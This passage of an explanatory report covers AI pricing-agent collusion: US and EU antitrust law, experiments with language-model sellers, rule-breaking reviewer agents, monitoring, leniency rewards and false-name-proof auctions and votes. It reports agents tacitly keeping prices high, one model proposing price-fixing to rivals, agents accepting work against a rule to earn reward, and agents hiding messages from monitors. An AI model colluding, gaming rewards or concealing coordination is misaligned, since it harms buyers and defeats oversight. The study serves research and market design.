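Only California's law would apply to the sensor suppliers. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*. A rented language model that looks up competitors' listed prices might fit this definition, but using it is illegal only as part of a conspiracy or with coercion, which the law doesn't define. Lawmakers dropped a plan to ban algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data. But they made it easier to bring a conspiracy claim, as Paul, Weiss explains.

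New York's law treats a landlord's reliance on such software as an unlawful agreement, so a plaintiff needn't prove that landlords made a deal with each other (New York State Senate, *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units*, 2025). The law doesn't apply if the landlords supplying the data all have the same owner. New Jersey's law similarly counts a company and whoever controls it as one owner. Under either law, the owner of ten apartment buildings can therefore coordinate rents across them, just as the owner of ten storefronts can coordinate prices.

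The New Jersey Legislature's *Forbidding the Algorithmic Inflation of Rent (FAIR) Act* (2026), as amended in June, comes closest to covering software that learned to collude by itself. It defines a tacit agreement as "mutual consent demonstrated without verbal or written communication", and a pattern of conduct can be enough to show one. If two landlords' agents learned to keep rents high without communicating, a court would have to decide whether software can consent for its owner, or whether an owner consents by noticing the pattern and leaving the agent running. The act also covers recommendations to several owners from "the same or a substantially similar" algorithm, but only if the algorithm facilitates an agreement on rents. So landlords who ask the same chatbot for advice wouldn't automatically break the law.

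### Europe in late 2026

The EU has relied on its existing rules. In a separate note, Morgan Lewis (2025) says European authorities are likely to consider Article 101 broad enough to cover pricing algorithms, and Perkins Coie reports that the European Commission has opened several investigations. Freshfields expects authorities to look more closely at how pricing systems work, including whether a vendor's shared design leads its clients to charge similar prices.

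The Commission can cite Eturas as a precedent in cases where users of a shared platform knew about a common restriction, but the case is much less useful against separate agents whose owners know nothing of any coordination. Emanuele Tarantino, the Commission's chief competition economist, has said that the risk of agents colluding on their own initiative requires "serious reflections", according to MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*.

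## How readily language-model agents collude, and what reduces it

The best-known evidence that software can learn to keep prices high comes from programs much simpler than today's agents. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each price will earn in each situation, usually picks the price with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another at random. The programs couldn't communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, the others punished it by charging less for a while, and then prices gradually rose again. This resembles the threat of a price war that holds a human cartel together.

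### The dispute over learned prices

Sceptics think the programs may have failed to learn how to compete. A program that rarely tries undercutting may never learn that it is profitable. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Hansen and colleagues showed an extreme case, in which two identical programs without any randomness always try the same prices at the same time, so neither learns what it would gain by undercutting alone. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work by Abada and colleagues in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough didn't collude. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel say in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only over periods too long to matter to a firm.

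*Learning to Charge More* (2025) borrows two terms for this dispute from a later paper by Calvano and colleagues. Collusion is *genuine* if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and *spurious* if the programs have merely failed to find a profitable price cut.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026) supports the sceptics. The researchers rebuilt the 2020 market and confirmed that a price cut lasting one round lost money in 92% of pairs. They then calculated the most profitable way to deviate from each pair's high prices, which raised the deviating program's profit by 17.5% on average. The programs kept prices high because they had never tried this strategy. Coordination also fell by 80% when the researchers froze the programs and paired them with partners from other runs.

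Buyers overpay whether collusion is spurious or genuine. Spurious collusion should end once one seller installs better software, but genuine collusion can survive this because a seller that calculates correctly has a reason to stay in the cartel.

### Prices set by language models

Language models don't need Q-learning's long training, so the objection about time mostly doesn't apply to them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself, but it couldn't message the other agent. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. At competitive prices, neither seller could earn more in that round by changing only its own price.

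In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), how far agents priced above the competitive level depended on a sentence in the prompt. Both versions of the prompt asked for maximum long-run profit. When the prompt also warned against actions that "undermine profitability", the agents came close to monopoly profits. When it instead mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, they charged less, though still more than the competitive price.

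Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up. They rewound finished runs, added a worry about price wars to an agent's notes, and let it choose a price again. It chose a higher one. This suggests the collusion was at least partly genuine.

When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the first prompt again led to higher prices than the second, but the effect was weaker. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, and only about 5% of runs ended above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was slightly below the competitive price.

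*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) compared newer models in a market with four sellers, running each combination of models 20 times for 200 rounds. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash) and turned its reasoning off or down to the minimum, so the results may not hold for stronger models. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. For some of the combinations, the table shows what share of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel the sellers captured.

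| Sellers | Share of the extra profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers didn't compete, and their prices drifted above what a monopoly would charge. Enough customers stopped buying that the sellers ended up worse off than they would have been under competition.

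Mixing models made no significant difference on average. The market with one seller of each model was close to competitive, but no individual mixture had a statistically significant effect after correcting for the number of mixtures tested. Within mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and tended to settle at the highest price, while the other sellers priced a few cents lower and took more of the sales. A regulator looking for the seller that raised prices could therefore miss the one that gained most.

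The sceptics' doubts apply to this market too. After round 30, Gemini agents that were newly undercut by a competitor lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%. Some of these undercuts may have been too small to matter, but sellers that rely on the threat of a price war should respond more often. The high prices therefore seem to result more from inertia than from deterrence.

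The number of sellers also matters, but adding a seller doesn't always lower prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran markets of DeepSeek-R1 agents told to value long-run profit. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. But four Claude agents came close to monopoly profits in Lee's market, so marketplace operators can't assume that four sellers are enough to prevent collusion.

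An owner can also make an agent more or less competitive without changing the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Agents that saw every past price, including the competitor's, and set a new price each round kept prices high. Agents that read summaries and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds ended up charging close to cost. When Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a similar market, hiding the competitor's prices or replacing the full history with a summary lowered prices most. They ran each variant only five times and results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

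Agents that can send messages may propose a cartel outright. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had suggested to rival agents in a business simulation that they all set the same prices, and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". One such report doesn't show how common this is.

### Reviewers that learn to ignore a rule

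Removing the reward for collusion may not stop agents that have already started colluding. This is hard to test in markets, because new agents may also start with high prices. Cahyono (2026) found this problem in a pilot for *Sticky Collusion* and switched to a task in which new agents reliably follow the rule.

Shi, Zhang and Yang designed a task in which two agents each check a piece of code for bugs and then review each other's work. An agent may accept the other's work only on the basis of its complete log. Logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but the agents have only two rounds of messages of up to 200 characters, so the rule always requires them to reject. However, an agent earns 10 points whenever its verdict matches whether the work was correct, and accepting usually earns more than rejecting. A run counts as collusive if both agents accept, which happened in 94% of runs across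 ten models.

Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had accepted in two episodes, then saved their history and continued the game from that point under different conditions. There were 15 saved histories for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
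| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops, reasons for verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
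| Reward stops, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion and memory kept it going. The collusion continued after the reward stopped, even in pairs that had begun by explicitly agreeing to accept each other's work and so might have been expected to reconsider.

Replacing one agent with a newcomer had mixed results. Without the reward, the newcomer never accepted, so no pair colluded, but the experienced agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. When the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When both agents were new, the figures were 2 of 15 for GPT-6-Luna and 4 of 15 for Gemini. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, with or without an experienced agent. Collusion also returned in 69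 of 90 runs in which the newcomer used a different model.

Cahyono then removed the cause by telling the agents that complete logs could now get through, and planted faulty work. The experienced agents accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini.

"Collusion" describes this behaviour only loosely. An agent's points for its own verdict don't depend on its partner's verdict, so it can gain from accepting work without any favour in return. The agents also mostly kept accepting work from a newcomer that rejected theirs, which looks more like carelessness than collusion, although with feedback switched off they may not have known about the rejections. In a smaller test, GPT-6-Luna agents didn't lie to protect their partners when an auditor asked whether the complete log had arrived. They truthfully answered no all 60 times.

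The experiment therefore shows that a habit of breaking a rule can outlast the reward that started it. It does not show that a price cartel would last as long. Cahyono studied only pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded episodes, which probably makes the habit look more durable than it is in general. In a pilot with database questions, GPT-6-Luna pairs almost stopped colluding once they had information that the reward had ended.

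### Planning to collude and doing it

Agents sometimes plan to collude and then don't follow through. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured plans and actions separately in *COLOSSEUM*. In their experiments, teams of agents divide up work, such as software tasks or hospital transfers, to maximise a joint score. Two agents on a team may get a private channel.

A judge model rates the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. To measure actions, the researchers calculate each agent's *regret*, or how much more it could have scored by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. They then subtract the pair's average regret from the other agents' average regret to get the *coalition advantage*. If the others could each have gained 5 more points and the pair only 2 each, the coalition advantage is 3.

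Across 19 models, giving two agents a private channel without telling them to collude raised the judge's rating by 0.51 points on average. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the pairs may have gained nothing. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance. GPT-4.1 mini showed a gain in a larger test, but the researchers had picked it because its effect already looked large.

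When the researchers told the pair to maximise its combined score, the advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. Even then, models whose messages looked more collusive didn't gain more, so the number of suspicious messages is a poor measure of harm.

These teams were supposed to share one goal, unlike agents whose owners compete. Outside such experiments, the independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had coordinated without being asked to during a security evaluation, but they all had the same owner. Agents can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so a transcript that looks harmless doesn't rule out coordination.

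### Penalties and warnings

Telling agents not to collude is easy but unreliable. Garra added a warning that someone was monitoring the market, which lowered the average price from 0.57 to 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared a ban in the prompt with outside enforcement in two-seller markets. According to Lee's summary, enforcement reduced collusion and the ban did not.

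Financial penalties worked better in the pricing experiments. Garra deducted expected damages from sellers' profits, with larger deductions for larger and longer overcharging. The average fell to 0.08, although the agents saw only their reduced profits and didn't know about the rule. This result comes from seven runs with one model. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar result from Chica and colleagues, who penalised firms using Q-learning for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew.

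Cahyono's unexplained penalty, by contrast, had no significant effect, and even the audit message worked well on only one model. The results may differ because a seller can lower its price a little at a time and see its profit improve, while a reviewer has to give up its habit altogether. Garra's regulator could also calculate the competitive price from the simulation's demand formula, an advantage real regulators lack.

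### Paying agents to inform

Competition authorities break up cartels by granting immunity to the first member that confesses. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the truck maker MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this for robots and other agents that act in the physical world. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. An agent that reports collusion receives a reward, which can come from the deposits of those it exposes.

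A reward for reporting a cartel has to make reporting worth more than staying in. Suppose two sensor suppliers each earn $3,000 a month from a cartel and have a discount factor of 0.8, which makes staying in worth $15,000. A supplier that undercuts its partner and reports the cartel in the same month earns almost $6,000 from that month's order. Reporting is therefore worth more if the reward is above about $9,000. A marketplace that holds a $10,000 deposit from each supplier could pay the reward from the partner's deposit.

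Liu and colleagues expect cartels to respond, and members could demand collateral from each other that an informer would lose. If each supplier put up $5,000, the reward for informing would have to exceed $14,000, which is more than the partner's deposit could cover. An agent might also accuse innocent competitors to collect the reward. Liu and colleagues therefore require accusers to pay a deposit, which they lose if the accusation fails. Cryptography keeps informers anonymous, but in a cartel of two the partner would still know who had informed.

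In tests with simulated and physical robots, the method performed about as well as a system without collusion. The method assumes an honest manager and agents that are independent of one another, and it requires evidence that the manager can check. Suppliers that agreed on prices in messages would have those messages to hand over as evidence, but suppliers that only watched each other's prices might have none.

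### Watching messages and prices

Monitoring private messages worked well in one test. Nakamura and colleagues had a model read the private channel and flag agents that were dividing tasks among themselves. The coalition advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4, although the confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from about 0.7 to 6.1.

This can't help against sellers that coordinate without messages. Their private notes may not be a reliable substitute, because agents misjudge their own situation. In four of Lee's runs, the Gemini sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, yet they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. DeepSeek agents wrote about tacit collusion even when they had settled near the competitive price.

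Authorities also screen prices and bids for suspicious patterns. Idowu and colleagues cite studies in which software distinguished rigged tenders from competitive ones by how the bids were distributed and whether firms took turns winning. The software was trained on known cartels between human-run firms, and colluding agents may leave different patterns.

### Changing the market or the agents' memory

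Adding a seller had the largest effect in Garra's experiment. The new seller picked random prices around the old competitive price, and the two original agents then priced below the new competitive price. Part of the effect was ordinary competition. Garra acknowledges that adding a real seller is a much bigger intervention than a warning or penalty.

A marketplace could more easily restrict what sellers see. Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one of two agents had less access to price data. Hiding the competitor's prices was also among the most effective changes that Bichler and colleagues tested. Sealed bids would have a similar effect. But on a site with public listings, a seller could look up the prices as a customer.

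Wiping agents' memory ended collusion in all of Cahyono's histories, while deleting only part of it usually didn't. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, collusion also stopped at once when agents remembered only their last two episodes, and faded when they remembered the last five. Wiping memory is harder to apply when agents have different owners, because a marketplace can't delete the memory of an agent that somebody else runs, and an owner who profits from a cartel has no reason to delete it.

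Wiping memory might not lower prices either. In Cahyono's market pilot, new agents set their first prices above the monopoly price. Memory can also discourage deception. The merchants' agents that Yang and colleagues tested went back to inventing product features when they couldn't remember what had lost them sales.

Cahyono's most reliable fix, which let the agents follow the rule, has no obvious equivalent in a market. Sellers keep prices high because it is profitable, and no technical fix removes that incentive.

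### Why copies and new names weaken these measures

Most penalties attach to an agent's identity, which its owner can replace. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer who responds to a sanction on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1" with slightly different parameters. If a new name costs $50 and the supplier can resume business immediately, it can avoid a $10,000 fine on the old name for $50 plus whatever its reputation was worth. It can avoid a ban the same way. The new agent can also start with a copy of the old one's memory, and Cahyono's results suggest that it would then keep the old habits.

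An owner with several storefronts in a cartel could also exploit leniency by having one confess and receive immunity, moving its business there, and abandoning the others with their fines unpaid. Or it could stage a cartel between two of its own identities and have one report the other. The owner would profit whenever the reward exceeded what the reported identity lost, so a marketplace shouldn't pay informers more than it collects from those they expose.

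The marketplace can keep an agent's deposit even if the agent changes its name, because it already holds the money. It can collect more than the deposit only if it traces the new name to the same owner.

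## Auctions and votes when one participant can pose as many

A marketplace that can't trace a new name to its owner can instead choose rules under which owners gain nothing by using extra names. A mechanism is *false-name-proof* if each participant does best by taking part under one name and reporting the truth, whatever the others do. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, formalize this definition for auctions, assuming that an owner can invent names but can't bid under another owner's name, and that the auctioneer doesn't know which names belong to the same owner.

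Ordinary truthfulness is a weaker requirement, because it only rules out gains from lying under a single name. In a majority vote between two options, nobody gains by voting for the option they like less, so the vote is truthful. But an owner with three names can outvote two honest voters.

Some truthful auctions resist false names. When the purchasing agent buys from the lowest bidder and pays the second-lowest bid, a supplier that adds a fake bid either changes nothing or lowers the price it receives. Auctions that sell several different goods at once are more vulnerable.

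### How two names can beat a truthful auction

Suppose a cloud company auctions two servers, A and B, and lets agents bid on either one or on the pair. This is a *combinatorial auction*, which is useful when goods are worth more together than apart. The standard truthful design is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) auction. The auctioneer accepts the combination of bids with the highest total. Each winner then pays the loss it causes the other bidders, which is the total value they would have received without it minus the total they receive with it. With a single good, the winner pays the runner-up's bid. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes the payment as the smallest bid that would still have won.

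One agent bids $10 for a pair of servers and has no use for just one. Another agent also needs both but values them at only $7, so it loses if both agents are honest. It can do better by entering under two names, each bidding $10 for one server.

| | Honest bids | With two false names |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | $10 for the pair, $7 for the pair | $10 for the pair, $10 for A, $10 for B |
| Highest total | $10 | $20 |
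| Who gets the servers | The agent that values them at $10 | The agent that values them at $7 |
| Seller's revenue | $7 | $0 |

The false names pay nothing because neither one, considered alone, appears to cause the other bidders a loss. Without the name that won A, the other bidders could get at most $10 in total, either from the honest agent winning the pair or from the other false name winning B. With that name present, they still get $10, because the other false name wins B. The same is true of the name that won B. Removing both names would reveal a $10 loss to the honest agent, but the payment rule removes only one name at a time.

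The attack can backfire. If a third agent bids $9 for A alone, the false name that wins A has to match that bid, so the attacker pays $9 for a pair it values at $7. An attacker therefore needs a fair idea of who else is bidding.

Agents that would have won anyway can also gain from false names. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, a bidder values each good at 7 and the pair at 14, and a rival bids 12 for the pair. The bidder pays 12 under one name, but only 5 + 5 = 10 under two.

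Conitzer and Yokoo describe another trick, in which the attacker abandons a name after it wins. Suppose one agent bids $100 for A and B together, another bids $40 for A alone, and the attacker values B at $20. The attacker bids $100 for A under one name and $60 for B under another. Both bids win, and the attacker owes $40 for A and nothing for B. It then ignores all messages to the first name and keeps B for free. The usual definition of false-name-proofness doesn't cover this trick, although most false-name-proof auctions resist it. Requiring a deposit on every bid would make the trick more expensive.

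### What a safe auction gives up

An auction is *efficient* if the goods always go to the bidders who value them most. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no combinatorial auction can be both efficient and false-name-proof. Their proof compares three situations, in each of which a rival bids $12 for the pair:

- Two agents want one server each, one A and the other B, and each values its server at $10. An efficient auction serves them both. Either agent would still win if its value were just over $2, and the auction couldn't then charge it more than that. The auction can't charge it more for reporting $10 either, or it would report the lower value. Each therefore pays at most about $2.
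- A single agent values each server at $10 and the pair at $20, so it should win both. It could pose as the two agents above and pay about $4, so a false-name-proof auction can't charge it more than that.
- A single agent values each server at $5 and the pair at $10. The rival should win, but the agent can report the values from the previous case and get the pair for about $4.

Every efficient auction therefore lets some bidder profit by lying. The result assumes that bidders know what the items are worth to them and can choose not to take part, and it requires honesty to be each bidder's best strategy whatever the others do. It doesn't rule out auctions that are efficient most of the time.

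VCG auctions are safe from bidders who pose as many when the goods are substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of some goods never reduces a bidder's demand for the others. An auction of identical sensors meets this condition if each extra sensor is worth no more to a buyer than the one before. The condition must hold for the bids agents submit as well as their true values. But sellers often choose a combinatorial auction because the goods are worth more together, and then the condition fails.

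The simplest false-name-proof alternative sells all the goods as one bundle to the highest bidder, at the second-highest bid for the bundle. In the server auction, the $10 agent wins and pays $7, and no bidder gains by using false names. But if one agent wants only A and values it at $9, and another wants only B and values it at $8, selling the bundle to one of them creates at most $9 of value, while selling A and B separately could create $17.

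A better design, the *Minimal Bundle* auction, starts with the highest bidder but gives it only the goods it needs. It then moves down the list and serves each bidder whose goods are still available. Each winner pays the highest competing bid for a bundle that overlaps with its own. Conitzer and Yokoo give an example with bids of $100 for A and B, $80 for C and D, $70 for B and D, $60 for C, and $50 for A. The $100 and $80 bidders win and pay $70 each. If the $100 bidder split itself in two, it would pay $120 in total, $50 for A and $70 for B. But this auction can also be inefficient, because it would sell two goods to an agent that bids $100 for the pair even if two other agents had each bid $90 for a different one of the goods.

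*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) cites a result that, under some mild assumptions, no false-name-proof auction of *m* different goods can guarantee more than 2/(*m* + 1) of the possible value. With nine goods, that is 20%. This is a worst case, and typical auctions may do much better.

An auction that resists false names can still be open to collusion. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, two bidders compete for two goods, A and B. One values A at 10, B at 9 and the pair at 18, and the other values A at 9, B at 10 and the pair at 18. The goods are substitutes, so a VCG auction is false-name-proof. If both bid honestly, each gets its favourite, pays 8 and gains 2. If each pretends to want only its favourite, both pay nothing and gain 10. A sale can also resist collusion but be open to false names. Suppose a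 seller offers one good at a fixed price and draws the buyer at random from those willing to pay it. A group of existing bidders can't gain by lying, but a single bidder can improve its odds by entering more names.

### When a supplier poses as a team

A purchasing agent faces a similar problem when several firms can do a job together. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues, 2011) studies buyers that don't know which parts of a job have the same owner, or whether one part is really several.

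Suppose one supplier can make, calibrate and ship a sensor for $9, and the cheapest alternative costs $12. In a VCG auction, the buyer pays the supplier $12, the highest price at which it would still have won. The supplier could instead pose as three firms that each charge $3 for one of the three steps. Each firm could have asked for up to $6 before their combined price exceeded $12, so the buyer pays each of them $6, or $18 in all.

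Iwasaki and colleagues' main remedy doubles a team's quoted cost for every member beyond the first. The three-name team's $9 then counts as $36, so it loses to the $12 alternative. But honest teams face the same penalty. If three separate firms could do the job for $9 in total and the only other supplier quoted $30, the buyer would choose that supplier and pay it $36.

Iwasaki and colleagues prove that the worst-case overpayment grows in proportion to 2*ⁿ*, where *n* is the number of possible team members, and that no false-name-proof rule in this setting can avoid such growth. Their remedy also assumes that each owner really controls only one part of the work. For owners that control several parts, they propose a rule with a spending ceiling set in advance. The buyer never pays more than the ceiling, but buys nothing if every team's cost, including a penalty for extra members, exceeds it.

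### Lotteries for a single good

Sellers don't always want the highest bidder to win. Concert organisers, for example, often sell tickets cheaply to give fans with less money a chance. If organisers limit tickets per buyer, resellers can use extra names to get around the limit.

Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, studied rules for allocating a single good when bidders can use false names. They required the rule to be truthful, treat bidders alike, always allocate the good, and charge nothing to a bidder who values it at zero. They also required that a bidder never gain by adding one false name. Only the second-price auction, with ties broken at random, meets all these conditions.

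Part of the proof shows why even a slight element of chance can make false names profitable. Suppose one bidder values the good at $20, all the others value it at $10, and the rule always gives the others a combined 20% chance of winning. With *n* others, each has a 20%/*n* chance. If one of them is a false name of the top bidder, it adds at least $10 × 0.2/*n* = $2/*n* to that bidder's expected gain. The false name is unprofitable only if each new competitor reduces the top bidder's gain under its own name by at least the same amount. But the sum 2/2 + 2/3 + 2/4 + … grows without limit, while the top bidder had at most $20 to lose. The others' chance must therefore shrink towards zero as their number grows. The rest of the proof shows that it must be zero even when there are only two bidders.

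A seller that wants a lottery has to drop one of the conditions. For example, in a raffle where each bidder's chance is proportional to what it spends, bidding under extra names doesn't help, but bidders no longer have a reason to reveal what the good is worth to them.

The seller can also aim for a weaker standard, that bidders don't gain on average from using false names if everyone else is honest. Pan and colleagues design a lottery that meets this standard under certain conditions on how values are distributed. With ten bidders whose values are spread evenly between $0 and $100, the ticket price is $90. If at least two bid $90 or more, which happens about 26% of the time, one of them wins at random and pays $90. Otherwise the seller holds a second-price auction. An eleventh name would raise the ticket price to about $91, which offsets the bidder's better odds of winning the lottery. But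 the seller has to know how values are distributed, and the guarantee can fail if other bidders use false names.

### How little a vote can respond

False names do even more damage to votes than to auctions, because a vote can't charge the winners. Suppose a marketplace lets agents vote between two rules, A and B. With unlimited free names, a false-name-proof vote can choose the option that everyone supports and otherwise flip a coin. An agent that prefers A then gains nothing by voting under extra names. Its first vote makes A win if nobody else has voted for B, and forces a coin flip if everyone else has voted for B. If the others are divided, there is a coin flip however the agent votes. But when 100 agents prefer A and one prefers B, each option has a 50% chance of winning.

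Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, proved that only one kind of voting rule treats all options alike, never makes it harmful to vote, and never rewards extra votes. With some fixed probability, such a rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, or flips a coin if the voters disagree. Suppose agents use the most responsive rule of this kind to choose one of forty suppliers, and all of them have the same favourite. That supplier wins only if it is one of the two drawn, which happens 5% of the time.

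The marketplace can escape the theorem by favouring one option. For example, it could require every voter to agree before it expels a supplier. Extra names would then be useless, because a second vote against expulsion adds nothing to the first. But any supplier could block its own expulsion with a single vote.

### Votes when names cost something

An extra name usually takes at least a little money or effort to create. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) gives every agent one free vote and charges *c* for each further one, on a scale where getting one's preferred option is worth 1. It identifies the most responsive false-name-proof rule for two options. Under this rule, if both options have votes, the leading one wins with probability 1/2 + *c* × (its lead), up to a maximum of 1. One more vote raises the probability by at most *c*, so it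 is never worth buying.

This rule can fail when agents with the same preference share the cost. Ten agents that each pay a tenth of the price of a name will buy it for a much smaller improvement than one agent paying alone would. A rule that resists such groups must therefore respond less to each vote. The table shows the chance that the leading option wins when *c* is 0.15.

| Votes | Names are free | Names cost 0.15 | Names cost 0.15 and groups share the cost |
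|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 to 2 | 50% | 65% | 57.5% |
| 5 to 2 | 50% | 95% | 66% |
| 600 to 400 | 50% | 100% | 56% |

As the number of voters grows, close results become less likely, and the rule for separate voters almost always chooses the majority's option. The rule that resists groups doesn't improve this way. Wagman and Conitzer calculate that if *c* is 0.1 and voters are evenly split on average, this rule will choose the minority's option at least 40% of the time in a very large electorate.

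The cost of a name also has to be large compared with what voters can gain. If a supplier stands to gain $10,000 from a vote and each name costs $50, then *c* is only 0.005, and even the rule for separate voters needs a lead of 100 votes before the outcome is certain. A designer has to set the rule for the voter with the most to gain and the cheapest names, and that voter's gain and costs may be hard to find out.

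### Sharing a reward

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna study fixed rewards that are available to everyone who takes part. Suppose a marketplace splits $1,000 equally among the names that join, and each name costs $1. If ten owners take part, each does best by creating 90 names when the others do the same. Each owner still receives $100 but spends $90 on names, so together they waste $900 of the reward. If names cost ten cents, each owner would create 900 of them, and together they would still waste $900.

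When ten owners have one name each, a second name adds about $82 to its owner's share, so raising the price above that would stop owners from buying one. But if owners also had to pay that price for their first name, honest owners would keep only about $18 each.

The marketplace could instead reduce the reward as more names appear. To be safe even when names are free, a rule must at least halve the payment per name with each new name. Otherwise, an owner could gain by using a second name. The best such rule pays each of *n* names $1,000/2*ⁿ*⁻¹. With ten honest owners, each receives about $2 and the marketplace withholds 98% of the reward. The marketplace could pay out the full reward by dividing it in proportion to stakes, but this would favour richer owners.

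False names can also undermine a cartel. In a *bidding ring*, buyers agree not to compete in an auction and share the savings. A member that joins under two names can collect two shares. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that in the second-price auctions they study, a ring can't resist this if it always chooses the member who values the item most to win and pays out all of its savings. A ring that destroys some of the savings can resist it and still be profitable, so false names make collusion less rewarding but don't prevent it.

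Some rules resist extra names only as long as the owner controls them all directly. Suppose several firms decide how many sensors to make, and the price falls as total output rises. An owner gains nothing by dividing its output among several names. But it might instead launch several agents, publicly commit each to maximising its own profit, and leave them to act independently. Competitors would treat the agents as separate firms and cut their own output. In an example based on Mazorra Roig and Della Penna's model, an owner with ten competitors would do best to launch 11 such agents, which would earn about three times as much as one. (Copies that can do extra work raise further problems, covered in the next section.)

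### Checking only some identities

A marketplace can avoid many of these losses by checking who is behind the names, though participants give up some anonymity. Conitzer and Yokoo explain that it needn't check everyone. Suppose A beats B by 60 votes to 40. The organiser asks 41 of A's voters to prove who they are. An owner with several names can answer for only one of them, so if all 41 answers are valid and different, A has more real supporters than B could have. If some voters don't answer, the organiser removes them and counts again.

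The server auction needs even fewer checks, because the seller asks only the two winners for identification. The attacker then has to abandon one of its names, and the honest agent ties with the remaining name instead of losing. If the attacker had bid slightly less than $10 under each name, the honest agent would win.

More generally, the organiser has to check at least two names in every group that could have profited if all its names had one owner. The method relies on an owner being unable to pass two checks, which the identity systems described earlier don't guarantee.

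### Large exchanges

In a large market, one participant usually has little influence on prices and so gains little by lying. *BRACE* is a design for exchanges in which participants swap bundles of goods without money, at prices the exchange computes. As the number of identities grows, the most any one identity can gain by lying shrinks towards zero.

*On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, December 2025) shows that this protection extends to owners if every owner's share of the identities shrinks towards zero as the market grows. But an owner that keeps, say, 5% of the identities can still move prices in its favour however large the market becomes, as long as some change in its reports would benefit it. The exchange's fairness guarantees apply only between identities and may fail between owners.

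Nag calculates how much each identity must cost to prevent this. The required cost falls as the market grows, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of identities, so an exchange 100 times larger would need to charge about a tenth as much per identity. The results assume that demand changes smoothly and that only one set of prices clears the market. Nag acknowledges that real markets can violate both assumptions, and an operator would have to estimate the constants in the formula.

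### Paying for referrals

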